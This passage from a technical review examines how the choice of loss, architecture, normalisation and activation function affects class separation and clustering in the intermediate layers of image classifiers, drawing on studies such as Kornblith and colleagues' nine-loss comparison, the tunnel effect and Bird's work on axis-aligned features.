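| Loss | Difference from ordinary cross-entropy | ImageNet accuracy | R² | Stanford Cars accuracy |
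|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | Softer targets | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | A separate yes-or-no decision for each class | 77.9% | 0.43 | 56.1% |
| Dropout | Random penultimate units switched off | 77.5% | 0.46 | 54.7% |
| Logit normalisation | Logits rescaled to a fixed length | 77.8% | 0.52 | 45.4% |
| Extra weight decay | Stronger penalty on the final weights | 77.7% | 0.57 | 50.3% |
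| Logit penalty | Penalty on large logits | 77.7% | 0.60 | 48.3% |
| Cosine softmax | Scores based on angles, not lengths | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% |
| Squared error | Squared distance from target scores | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% |

Accuracy on ImageNet varied by less than one percentage point across the losses, while R² more than doubled. Ordinary cross-entropy separated the ImageNet classes least, but its features were the best for recognising cars. Losses with higher R² tended to have lower average accuracy on eight transfer tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The same trade-off appeared within cosine softmax, where raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.08, which increases R², cut accuracy on cars from 62.9% to 25.7%.

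A likely reason is that packing the images of a class together removes differences that another task needs. The exception, a collection of 37 cat and dog breeds, supports this because 25 of the breeds are themselves ImageNet classes. On that collection, label smoothing did slightly better than cross-entropy (92.9% against 92.0%).

To find where these differences began, Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA between the residual blocks of 18 networks, two per loss, on the ImageNet validation images. Through most of the network, corresponding blocks were very similar whatever the loss. Consistent differences appeared only in the last third, from about block 13. The seed does not explain these differences, because in the last few layers two cross-entropy networks with different seeds were much more alike than a cross-entropy network and one trained with another loss.

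The share of activations above zero, a simpler measure, showed the same pattern. It was similar for every loss in the first three of ResNet-50's four stages. In the penultimate layer, it was 92.8% with cross-entropy but below 25% with logit normalisation, cosine softmax and squared error.

Fine-tuning, which adapts all the weights to the new task, nearly erased the differences in transfer. Accuracy on Stanford Cars was 91.3% for networks pretrained with cross-entropy, 91.3% for cosine softmax and 91.4% for squared error. This fits the CKA results, because fine-tuning mainly changes the late layers, where the choice of loss had made a difference.

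Kornblith and colleagues repeated the study with Inception v3, a convolutional network without skip connections. They kept the settings they had tuned for ResNet-50, except for training length. R² again ranged from 0.36 with cross-entropy to 0.84 with squared error, while accuracy on cars fell from 64.4% to 18.8%. CKA differed between losses only in the later layers. The pattern therefore does not depend on skip connections, though both networks are convolutional and were trained on ImageNet.

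### What the similar early layers can show

These results show that the early layers are insensitive to this particular choice of loss. The architecture could explain the similarity between those layers, but so could the photographs, labels or optimiser, which were also the same for all 18 networks.

The nine losses are also alike in an important way. All of them reward a high score for the correct class, and all of them act at or next to the output. If h is the activation vector of an early layer and z the list of logits, the gradient that reaches h is

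∂L/∂h = Jᵀ ∂L/∂z,

where J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to h. Only the last factor depends directly on the loss. Suppose a ten-class network gives every class a logit of zero. With cross-entropy, ∂L/∂z is −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the others. With half the squared error and targets of 1 and 0, it is −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The cosine between these two lists is 0.95, so both losses initially push the early layers in nearly the same direction. They diverge more once the network classifies well, since squared error also penalises scores above the target. This could explain part of the similarity, but a small difference in gradients can still add up over a long training run.

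Kornblith and colleagues also compared a trained network with an untrained one, after computing the untrained network's batch normalisation averages on the training images. If untrained early layers matched trained ones as closely as trained ones match each other, the architecture and the photographs could explain the similarity. They show this control as a heat map and don't estimate how much of the similarity it accounts for. A large gap between trained and untrained layers would show that training matters, but not which part of training.

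Class separation can grow with depth even when training uses no labels. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) measured it in deep belief networks, which learn to model the images themselves, one layer at a time. On MNIST, the digit classes became steadily more separate for tens of layers. Well-separated classes in an intermediate layer are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of a classification loss.

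Since CKA mostly reflects high-variance directions, a loss could also change a subtle feature in an early layer without lowering the score noticeably.

### A constant rate of separation

How far back the loss could matter depends partly on where the classes separate. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured this at every layer with

D = Tr(S_W S_B⁺),

where S_W is the covariance within classes, S_B is the covariance of the class averages and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which limits the comparison to directions in which the class averages differ. A lower D means better separation. In trained networks, they found that

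D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0,

where D_0 is the value for the raw images, D_l is the value after l layers and ρ is a constant below 1. Each layer thus reduces D by about the same factor. In a 20-layer perceptron trained on Fashion-MNIST, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers.

The law closely fit nine perceptrons with different depths and optimisers, with a correlation of −0.997 or stronger between the logarithm of D and the layer number. But He and Su chose the learning rate that gave the best fit for each network, which makes the law look more exact than it would with ordinary tuning. They also measured D on the training set, which had only 1,000 images, each shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels.

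The rate depends heavily on the architecture and the data:

- **Depth.** More layers do not always end in better separation, because ρ can move closer to 1. On Fashion-MNIST, 20-layer networks ended with a higher D than 8-layer ones. The best depth was 6 for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10.
- **Width.** Layers of only 20 units separated the classes poorly. Beyond a certain width, extra units may bring little further benefit.
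- **Normalisation.** The pattern disappeared without batch normalisation.
- **Type of layer.** In shallow residual networks, the constant factor applied to whole blocks instead of single layers. It was less clear in ResNet-18 and absent in BERT, a language model.

The pattern also depends on training, since D can rise from layer to layer in an untrained network. Early in training, the first layers improve fastest and the later ones catch up. In the 20-layer perceptron, the constant rate appeared by epoch 100, while D in the last hidden layer kept changing until after epoch 400. Features in an intermediate layer can thus reach their characteristic structure well before those in the last hidden layer collapse. He and Su's main experiments vary the network, the data and the optimiser but not the loss, so they don't show whether another loss would change ρ.

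### Depth and width in linear networks

Theorists have derived similar patterns for deep linear networks. They usually measure the ratio of total within-class variance to total between-class variance, Tr(S_W)/Tr(S_B), because linear layers leave He and Su's D roughly unchanged.

For example, suppose a layer has two units, and two classes have averages of 3 and −3 on the first unit and 0 on the second, with a variance of 1 within each class on both units. The variance ratio is (1 + 1)/9 = 0.22, but D is 1/9 = 0.11 because it ignores the second unit. If the next layer doubles the first unit's output, the ratio falls to (4 + 1)/36 = 0.14, but D stays at 4/36 = 0.11. The classes overlap as much as before, but a plot would show them as more compact relative to the gap between them.

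*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) proved that the spread within classes shrinks by a roughly constant factor per layer in linear networks, under assumptions about the inputs and the trained weights. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) also derived a steady decline and measured one in ReLU networks.

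Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, derived the factor itself. For C classes and L hidden layers of N units, each layer multiplies the variance ratio by

(1 − C/N) / (1 + (r − C)/N),

where r is a rate that depends on the data and the network. Over all the layers, the ratio shrinks by a factor of roughly exp(−rL/N). In wide networks, r itself depends on depth and width only through L/N, so a network twice as deep and twice as wide should compress the classes equally.

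With five classes, 16 layers of 256 units and r = 20, each layer multiplies the ratio by 0.926, so all 16 together reduce it to 29% of its original value. Doubling both depth and width also reduces it to 29%. If only the width doubles, the equations for r give about 26, and the ratio falls only to 45%.

The theory describes the most probable features of a network whose weights have a Gaussian prior and whose targets contain Gaussian noise. It also assumes that swapping two classes, or two images within a class, leaves the table of input similarities unchanged. Real images do not meet that condition, and Gawade and colleagues state that the law does not hold for general samples of data. When they trained linear networks on random samples from four Gaussian classes, the first layers compressed the classes more slowly than predicted, while later layers compressed them by the predicted factor.

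### The tunnel effect

The accuracy of a linear probe often stops improving long before the last layer. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) divides image classifiers at the point where this happens. It calls the earlier layers the extractor, because they make the classes linearly separable, and the later layers the tunnel, because they mostly compress the result. The table gives the layer at which a probe first reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. CINIC-10 is a larger collection of photographs with ten classes.

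| Network | Total layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 13 | 4 | – | – |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 | 29 | 17 |

In the VGG-19 tunnel, the features of images in the same class moved closer together while the class centres moved apart. The number of dimensions with appreciable variance fell to about the number of classes. Masarczyk and colleagues illustrate this compression with UMAP plots of layers 7 and 18. A linear classifier does almost as well on layer 7 as on the final features, so the tighter clusters in the later plot don't mean the network can distinguish the classes much better.

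Making a perceptron deeper lengthened only the tunnel, which always began at about layer 4. Widening the layers usually moved the start slightly earlier, from layer 8 to layer 7 in VGG-19 when the width rose from a quarter of the standard to the standard. ResNet-34 did not follow this trend consistently. Greater width can lengthen the tunnel here and still weaken compression in Gawade and colleagues' theory, because a probe measures at which layer the classes become separable, while the variance ratio measures how tightly they are packed.

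More classes shortened the tunnel, whereas more images had little effect in VGG-19. It is therefore risky to apply Kornblith and colleagues' "last third" to every network, because they used ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which should favour a short tunnel. If losses differ mainly in how they compress features, a plain network such as VGG-19 trained on ten classes could show differences from about layer 7 of 19. Masarczyk and colleagues did not vary the loss, so their results suggest this but do not test it.

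The tunnel also depends little on which classes the network learns. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the extractor and tunnel after each task. With the first task's extractor, accuracy on the first task was 92.0% with its own tunnel and 92.5% with the second task's tunnel. With the second task's extractor, accuracy on the first task was only about 51% with either tunnel. But a tunnel trained on fewer classes did poorly on a task with more classes.

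Compression in the tunnel made features transfer less well, as in the nine-loss study. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on ten classes from CIFAR-100, the best features usually came from the last layer before the tunnel. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) examines how universal the tunnel effect is and names neural collapse in intermediate layers as the effect's likely cause.

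### Collapse before the last layer

*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) reported that collapse also occurs in earlier layers, in a weaker form. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) used a similar design, a perceptron with six hidden layers of 4,096 units trained with squared error. They did ten runs on each of four image datasets. The spread within classes, relative to the differences between class averages, fell with depth, and it fell at every layer as training continued. In the last hidden layer, their measure of this spread fell from 1.25 to 0.004 on MNIST and from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10. The experiment shows that collapse under squared error also occurs in earlier layers, but it doesn't show that cross-entropy would behave differently, because they used only one loss.

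Targets can shape intermediate layers even when there are no classes. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) trained networks with squared error to predict numbers, such as a person's age from a photograph. In several later layers, nearly all the variance lay in as many directions as there were target numbers (one, in the case of age). The arrangement of the inputs in these layers also closely matched that of the targets, as measured by CKA. Kornblith and colleagues gave all their networks the same labels, so their comparison could not detect this kind of influence. A layer that is insensitive to the choice between cross-entropy and squared error can still depend strongly on what the network has to predict.

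Rangamani and Unal found that this collapse required weight decay. Rupa found that depth, width and weight decay changed how quickly the penultimate layer of classifiers collapsed, but had little effect on the average length of its activation vectors when it did. If two networks trained with different losses also differ in weight decay, the weight decay could therefore explain a difference in their intermediate layers.

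### Transformers

Small vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them in a series of blocks, do not show the same gradual build-up. *Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, 2024) reports the first layer at which nearly every image could be classified by finding the class with the closest average features. In a five-layer perceptron trained on Fashion-MNIST, this was layer 4. In vision transformers with one to four blocks, the layer number was always one more than the number of blocks, so an extra block delayed the collapse instead of adding another collapsed layer.

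Liu then replaced the trainable weights in the transformers' fully connected layers with fixed ones arranged as a simplex. With three blocks, this version had 3.2 million trainable weights instead of 9.5 million, and its test accuracy was 89.78%, compared with 89.80% for the ordinary version. The features in these layers are evidently quite flexible, since the network performs about as well with weights that training cannot adjust. Liu used only cross-entropy, and the networks were far smaller than ordinary vision transformers, so this is weak evidence about how far back from the output a change of loss would affect the features in a large one.

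Theory does not yet fill this gap. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the proofs about optimal solutions to these architectures, but Rangamani and Unal point out that no one has yet explained how collapse emerges in different types of layers.

### Attaching the loss to hidden layers

In all these experiments, the loss reaches the intermediate layers only through the layers after them. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2023), in *Hidden Classification Layers*, removed that restriction. They attached a linear classifier to each hidden layer and trained the whole network on

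L = CE_output + Σ_j λ_j CE_j,

where CE_j is the cross-entropy of the classifier attached to layer j, and λ_j sets its strength. If every λ_j is zero, this is ordinary training. Otherwise, each layer has a direct incentive to make the classes linearly separable. The extra classifiers do not feed into the later layers, so the path from image to output is the same as in the original network.

Apicella and colleagues tested two small convolutional networks and ResNet-18. Class separation, scored from the distances within and between classes, improved in almost all cases on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 66.2% to 71.5% for LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, and from 86.3% to 89.0% for ResNet-18. With augmented images, ResNet-18 gained only 0.2 percentage points. The modified networks had additional settings to tune, the λ values, which may account for some of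 the improvement.

The loss can therefore affect intermediate layers when it acts on them directly. But even in these networks, class separation improved slightly or fluctuated over the first layers and rose sharply only in the last ones. One possible reason is that the first few convolutional layers respond to small patches of an image, which may contain too little information to tell a cat from a dog, whichever loss is used.

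## What changes when the architecture changes and the loss stays the same?

In ResNet-50, changing the classification loss mainly affects the last third of the network. Nguyen and Kornblith ran both this kind of experiment and the reverse, which keeps the loss and changes the architecture. They measured clusterability at each layer in both, so the two effects can be compared on the same scale.

### Searching for hidden subclasses

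The researchers trained their networks on broad labels only, then clustered held-out images from one broad class at a time to test whether this recovered the class's four subclasses. The dataset entity-13 has 13 broad classes, including birds, furniture and garments. Two other datasets, living-17 and nonliving-26, cover 17 kinds of living thing and 26 kinds of object. The loss doesn't reward a network for separating the subclasses, so any separation is a by-product of how the network processes the images.

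The separation was often weak. In the penultimate layer of VGG-16, purity was 0.37 on entity-13, 0.36 on living-17 and 0.38 on nonliving-26. Random clusters of equal size would score about 0.31 if there were four clusters per broad class. The VGG-16 scores come from a preliminary test on unscaled activation vectors. Scaling the vectors to length 1, as in the main experiments, improved the clustering.

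Nguyen and Kornblith also made a shuffled version of entity-13 by assigning the subclasses to the 13 classes at random, so one class might contain a bird, a chair, a coat and a truck. The table gives accuracy on the broad classes, averaged over three runs, and describes the AMI between clusters and subclasses.

| Architecture | Accuracy, natural classes | Accuracy, shuffled classes | Subclass clusters |
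|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 88.3% | AMI tends to rise with depth and peaks at the end |
| VGG-16 | 86.3% | 76.5% | AMI peaks at the first of three fully connected layers |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 86.6% | 78.1% | Same peak as plain VGG-16, but in an earlier layer |
| VGG-16 with layer normalisation | 77.2% | 73.6% | Higher AMI in intermediate layers, but no higher peak |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 81.3% | 72.6% | Lower peak than ResNet-50 |

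In ResNet-50, the subclasses are about as distinct in the penultimate layer as they are anywhere in the network, while in VGG-16 they are most distinct just before that layer. Comparing plots of the two penultimate layers could therefore suggest that VGG-16 separates the subclasses less than it does.

These networks differed in more than architecture. ResNet-50 was more accurate than VGG-16, and its learning rate was ten times higher. Better training might explain a higher AMI, but it less obviously explains a peak in a different place.

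### New labels and a new loss

Shuffling the classes raised AMI throughout VGG-16 and ResNet-50, most near the end of each network. Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that a network can recognise birds by the features they share, without distinguishing between species. If a class contains a bird, a chair, a coat and a truck, the simplest solution may be to learn separate features for each and combine them at the end.

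Part of the increase probably comes from an easier test. After shuffling, the clustering algorithm has to separate birds from chairs instead of one kind of bird from another, which should be easier with almost any features. Clustering the shuffled groups in a network trained on the natural classes would show how much the easier test contributes.

Changing the loss had a more limited effect. On living-17, ResNet-50 trained with squared error had nearly the same AMI as with cross-entropy at most layers, and a lower AMI only in the later ones. This late drop was steeper on the shuffled classes. The learning rate was 0.001 for squared error and 0.1 for cross-entropy, so the loss may not account for the whole drop. Still, the result agrees with the nine-loss study, which used a different measure. Using VGG-16 instead of ResNet-50, or adding normalisation to VGG-16, changed AMI in the intermediate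 layers, where changing the loss made little difference.

Nguyen and Kornblith also used the networks from the nine-loss study to cluster images from four other collections: flowers, aerial photographs, pets and cars. Squared error gave the worst clusters and cosine softmax the next worst. Ordinary cross-entropy had been best for linear probes, but dropout, label smoothing and sigmoid cross-entropy often gave better clusters, especially for pets. The ranking of losses therefore depends on whether the features are tested with linear probes or by clustering without labels.

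Networks trained on the subclasses recovered the groups in these collections only slightly better than networks trained on the broad classes, except on pets, where some breeds were also training subclasses.

### Similar scores, different clusters

Three runs of VGG-16 with different seeds had almost the same AMI at every layer. Yet the clusters themselves contained different images. Nguyen and Kornblith measured this with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts the pairs of images that two clusterings both put together:

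ARI = (N − E) / (M − E).

N is the number of such pairs, E is the number expected by chance and M is the average number of same-cluster pairs in the two clusterings. Identical clusterings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

For example, two runs might each split three cats (c1 to c3) and three dogs (d1 to d3) into two groups. One run groups them as {c1, c2, d3} and {c3, d1, d2}, and the other as {c2, c3, d1} and {c1, d2, d3}. Both have a purity of 0.67 and the same AMI. Each run puts 6 of the 15 pairs together, so M is 6 and E is 6 × 6/15 = 2.4. Only two pairs, c1 with d3 and c3 with d1, are together in both runs. The ARI is (2 − 2.4)/(6 − 2.4) = −0.11, so the two runs agree slightly less than expected by chance.

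For networks trained on the natural classes, ARI was low in most layers. In VGG-16 it tended to be highest in the first convolutional layer, and in ResNet-50 it was relatively high near both ends. With the shuffled classes, agreement rose in the last layers, where the clusters also matched the subclasses well.

An unexpected group inside a class may therefore be specific to one training run, even if the group exists in the layer's activations and every t-SNE seed shows it. Rerunning t-SNE with a new seed can't reveal this, because the activation vectors stay the same. The analyst has to retrain the network and check whether the same images group together again.

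### Batch normalisation

Adding batch normalisation to VGG-16 gives the cleanest architectural comparison in the study, because it is a smaller change than switching to ResNet-50 and left accuracy on entity-13 almost the same (86.6% against 86.3%). The subclasses became easier to recover in the intermediate layers, with a larger gain on the shuffled classes, but the highest AMI in the network did not increase. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within each image instead of over a batch, had a smaller effect. Nguyen and Kornblith found the differences between the two normalisations perplexing and knew of no explanation.

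Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, looked at ordinary classes instead of hidden subclasses. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, each with and without batch normalisation, using cross-entropy and four seeds per version. For each layer they averaged every filter's output over the image, scaled the resulting vector to length 1 and computed the Davies–Bouldin index:

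DBI = (1/k) Σ_i max_{j≠i} (s_i + s_j) / d_ij.

Here k is the number of classes, s_i is the average distance of class i's images from their centre, and d_ij is the distance between the centres of classes i and j. A lower DBI means better separation. If two classes each have s_i = 1 and their centres are 4 apart, the DBI is 0.5. Moving the centres 8 apart lowers it to 0.25.

The classes were generally better separated with batch normalisation, except in layers 11 and 12 of VGG-16. The MNIST result is more convincing because those networks shared their training settings and had nearly equal test accuracy (99.20% with normalisation, 99.15% without). The CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation used a learning rate ten times higher than those without it and reached 86.0% test accuracy, compared with 79.4%, so better training could account for some of their separation. All the DBI values are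 for training images.

The researchers then ran k-means clustering without the class labels and used the DBI to choose the number of clusters, from 2 to 15. In the final layers the best number was 10, the number of classes, with or without batch normalisation. In VGG-16 with normalisation, the number rose early and then stayed steady until the last two layers. Without normalisation, it dropped sharply in the middle layers and rose again near the end. This fits Nguyen and Kornblith's finding that groups form in earlier layers with batch normalisation. On MNIST, however, the clusters found without labels were slightly less distinct with batch normalisation in every layer except the last.

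Batch normalisation had no consistent effect on how many activations were zero. With it, zeros were generally less common on MNIST and more common on CIFAR-10, so anyone generalising from a plot or statistic of one network would have been wrong about the other.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

Vision transformers differ from convolutional networks much more fundamentally. A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch of the image. In every block, self-attention updates each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens, however far apart their patches are. By contrast, each unit in an early convolutional layer receives input from only a small area of the image.

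In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared several vision transformers and ResNets, mostly trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images. They used debiased CKA to measure the similarity between layers of the same network. The ResNet layers fell into stages, with little similarity between early and late layers, while the transformer layers were far more alike throughout.

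A comparison of a ResNet and a transformer showed that their layers don't correspond one to one. The lower half of the ResNet, about 60 layers when normalisation and other intermediate steps are counted separately, resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer. The upper half of the ResNet resembled about the next third of the transformer. The last third of the transformer was unlike any part of the ResNet. If an analyst plots the middle layer of each network, the plots may differ partly because those layers don't correspond.

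To find out why the networks differ, Raghu and colleagues examined attention heads, the parts of a self-attention step that each compute a separate weighted average. In the lowest layers, some heads drew mainly on nearby patches and others on the whole image. The researchers grouped the first block's heads by attention distance and compared each group's output with that of early ResNet layers. Similarity fell steadily as the distance grew, so access to the whole image accounts for at least some of the difference in early features.

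Skip connections help explain why transformer layers resemble one another. In transformers trained without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block had little in common with those after it. Removing the connections from a middle block lowered accuracy by 4%. This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison between finished models, because the rest of the architecture stayed the same.

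A small change at the output also affected the late layers. The standard vision transformer computes its class scores from an extra token, the class token. In its last block, most of the other tokens still resembled their own image patch more than other patches. Raghu and colleagues trained another version that averages all the tokens before classifying. Its tokens corresponded much less closely to their own patches, and a linear classifier trained on a single token from the highest layer did about as well as one trained on all of them pooled. In the standard version, classifiers trained on single patch tokens did poorly. Anyone plotting a transformer layer has to choose between the class token and an average of the patch tokens, and this experiment suggests that the choice can matter a great deal.

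The amount of training data changes the comparison too. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet did not learn to use nearby patches in their early layers, and they classified images less accurately. Linear probes on their middle layers were about 30 percentage points less accurate than probes on the same architectures trained on JFT-300M, a larger dataset. When the largest transformers were trained on JFT-300M, probes on their middle layers were more accurate than probes on the middle layers of the ResNets.

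Nguyen and Kornblith describe the transformers as less clusterable than ResNets that perform similarly, but on entity-13 the transformer's accuracy was 81.3% and ResNet-50's was 92.2%. Entity-13 has only about 67,600 training images, and they trained the transformer with a different optimiser, AdamW, and much stronger weight decay. Its weaker subclass clusters may therefore reflect a shortage of data or the training settings more than the architecture.

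### Activation functions and the axes

Most networks apply their activation function to each unit separately. George Bird, a doctoral researcher at the University of Manchester, argues that this treats a layer's axes differently from other directions and that features gather along them. An axis is the direction in which one unit's value changes while the others stay at zero.

The standard version of tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, acts on each coordinate:

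f(x) = (tanh x_1, …, tanh x_n).

Bird compares it with a rotation-symmetric version, which changes only the length of the vector:

g(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x / ‖x‖.

| Input | Standard tanh | Rotation-symmetric tanh |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0.995, 0) | (0.995, 0) |
| (3, 3) | (0.995, 0.995) | (0.707, 0.707) |
| (4.24, 0) | (1.000, 0) | (1.000, 0) |

Standard tanh and the rotation-symmetric version agree along the axes and differ everywhere else. The inputs (3, 3) and (4.24, 0) have the same length and are 45 degrees apart. Standard tanh turns them into vectors of length 1.41 and 1.00, so its effect depends on direction. The rotation-symmetric version gives both a length of 1.00, and rotating the input rotates the output by the same angle.

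Bird's explanation is that a direction-dependent function is more useful for the network's task in some regions of the layer than in others, so training moves activation vectors towards those regions. Standard tanh treats all units alike and treats positive and negative values as mirror images, so each useful region has copies around the other axes, and the features can spread over these copies without merging. With the rotation-symmetric function, no direction has an advantage. This mechanism is plausible but unproven, and it doesn't predict how many clusters will form or whether they will lie on the axes or between them.

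Common plots and scores can't detect such alignment. Rotating all of a layer's activation vectors wouldn't change the results of t-SNE, CKA or R², and PCA computes new axes from the data. Bird therefore designed two plots that use the axes of the activation function.

### Two plots for detecting alignment

The earlier plot comes from Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*. It works like a beam of light that turns through the layer and counts the activation vectors it hits:

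1. Choose two perpendicular axes, a and b.
2. Point the beam in the direction s(θ) = a cos θ + b sin θ, where θ is the angle from a.
3. Count the share of activation vectors x for which x·s(θ) / ‖x‖ is at least 0.9. These vectors lie within about 26 degrees of the beam.
4. Turn the beam through a full circle and plot the share against θ.
5. Repeat this for every pair of axes.

If the vectors gather along the axes, the curve peaks at 0 degrees and every 90 degrees after that. Peaks halfway between the axes mean the vectors avoid the axes. In a layer with 24 units, a randomly oriented vector would almost never fall inside the beam, so even a modest peak is informative. The method ignores the vectors' lengths, and a wide beam blurs nearby clusters together.

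In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, Bird (2025) plots the coordinates themselves to keep the lengths. For each pair of axes, the program projects each activation vector onto their plane and plots the two coordinates if the projection has more than 75% of the vector's length. It then overlays the plots for all pairs and colours the result by density. Each plane's plot is an ordinary linear projection that omits most of the images.

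The combined picture has its own artefacts. With 18 units there are 153 planes, and each axis belongs to 17 of them. A vector that lies along an axis therefore appears up to 17 times, while one halfway between two axes may appear once. Random variation near the axes is also counted repeatedly and can produce bright spots there. Bird tested this by taking networks that have no special directions and measuring them along a rotated set of axes. The spots still appeared, so they must come from the method.

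### Rotating and removing the axes

Bird tested the idea on autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. All the plots show the compressed layer. No activation function came before it, so the range of tanh could not have forced the vectors into any shape. Any alignment with the axes must have developed through training, because of the activation functions in later layers.

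In the experiment with rotated axes, Bird applied tanh along directions that did not match the individual units. Before training, almost no images fell within the beam. After training on MNIST, the counts rose and fell in step with the new axes. In some planes, up to about 90% of the images fell within the beam, but in many others very few did. When Bird repeated the measurement in a smaller network, random axes gave no signal and the units' own axes gave only one small peak. The features had aligned with the directions along which tanh was applied, so alignment with individual units is not inevitable.

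Some directions seemed to have a recognisable meaning. In an autoencoder trained on CIFAR images, one direction separated ships and planes from most animals, which Bird interprets as a response to sky and water. This direction roughly matched the horizontal spread of a UMAP plot of the same layer. Bird chose these examples by hand and calls the interpretations subjective.

The other experiment removed the special directions by replacing standard tanh with the rotation-symmetric version. Bird trained five autoencoders with each function on CIFAR, with 18 units in the compressed layer. All five networks with standard tanh developed narrow beams of features along the axes or at fixed angles between them. The five with the rotation-symmetric version had broader, rounder distributions with no consistent alignment.

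Late in training, about 200,000 dots passed the plot's threshold in the standard networks and about 2,000 in the rotation-symmetric ones. Bird concludes that a great majority of the features in the standard networks had aligned. The count alone doesn't show this, because one image can appear 17 times, so 200,000 dots could come from about 12,000 of the 50,000 training images. The hundredfold difference between the two kinds of network is much better evidence than the count.

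In deeper autoencoders, some beams slowly moved onto the axes as training continued. The rotation-symmetric versions also formed some clusters, but these did not line up with the axes, and Bird attributes them to the images or the task. The same contrast appeared with leaky ReLU, which scales down negative sums and has no upper limit, so the contrast doesn't depend on the flat ends of tanh.

These experiments isolate the activation function unusually well, but they cover only small, fully connected autoencoders. One researcher did all the work, and the main evidence is the appearance of the plots. Bird deliberately chose reconstruction over classification because a classifier has one output per class, which gives its outputs special axes too. This choice made the cause clearer but left open whether the effect matters in classifiers.

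### Would classifiers behave the same way?

The follow-up *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) does include classifiers. Its main purpose is to let a network add or remove units during training. With the rotation-symmetric function, a program can rotate a layer's features without changing what the network computes. It rotates them until each unit has a single incoming connection, then deletes the weakest units. Removing half of the 100 units in one layer changed the outputs by about 4%.

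To compare activation functions, Bird trained perceptrons with two hidden layers of 100 units on CIFAR-10, 40 times each with standard tanh and a rotation-symmetric version, keeping other conditions the same. Bird measured the weight matrices' singular values, which describe how strongly a layer's weights stretch different directions. All of them started at 1. With the rotation-symmetric version, the singular values of the first two weight matrices soon split into a small group that stayed large and a bigger group that shrank towards zero. With standard tanh, they mostly stayed in one broad group.

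The activation function can therefore change what a classifier learns even when the objective stays the same. But singular values describe weights, and they don't change when a layer's features are rotated. The follow-up doesn't test whether a classifier's features gather along the axes.

There is a reason to expect that they might. Suppose the penultimate layer produces the features h and the final weights are W. For any rotation R,

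(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh.

Rotating the features and the final weights together doesn't change the logits, so it doesn't change any loss computed from them. It doesn't change ordinary weight decay on the final weights either, because rotation preserves length. The loss can be lower when classes are equally spaced, as in neural collapse, but it is the same for every orientation of that arrangement. Any preferred orientation must come from something else, and obvious candidates include the activation function, as well as Adam and dropout, which act on individual weights and units.

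A test on classifiers would have to measure alignment, because class labels can produce clusters with either activation function. One simple score for an activation vector is the share of its squared length that lies along its largest coordinate:

max_k x_k² / ‖x‖².

The alignment measure is 1 for a vector on an axis. Averaging it over many images, then repeating this with the features randomly rotated, would show whether the alignment is greater than chance. The features should be measured before the activation function, since ReLU would set their negative values to zero.

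The experiment would test both versions of tanh with each of several losses, using the same optimiser throughout and several seeds per combination. It would also need networks with tanh applied along rotated axes. If the features aligned with the rotated axes under every loss, the activation function would be the cause. If they stayed aligned with the original units, the optimiser would be a more likely explanation. Bird's results concern hidden layers in general, so the experiment should measure intermediate layers and convolutional networks as well as the penultimate layer of a perceptron.

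## Across many models, does architecture or objective explain more?

The experiments described so far change one thing at a time in networks that the researchers trained themselves. Another approach is to download dozens of already trained vision models, run the same images through all of them and look for what models with similar features have in common.

These surveys cover a much wider range of objectives than cross-entropy and squared error, which are two ways to learn the same labels. Some of the surveyed models learned from labels, but others did not. Many self-supervised models, which use no labels, learn to recognise two altered copies (views) of a photograph as the same image. Image-text models, such as CLIP, learn to match photographs with their captions. The drawback is that models with the same objective often have other things in common.

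### Similarities that carry over between datasets

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues compared 64 models: 24 convolutional networks and 40 transformers. They computed linear CKA between the final features of every pair of models on each of 23 image collections, including ImageNet, flowers, satellite photographs and medical images. They then checked whether the most similar pairs on one collection were also the most similar on another.

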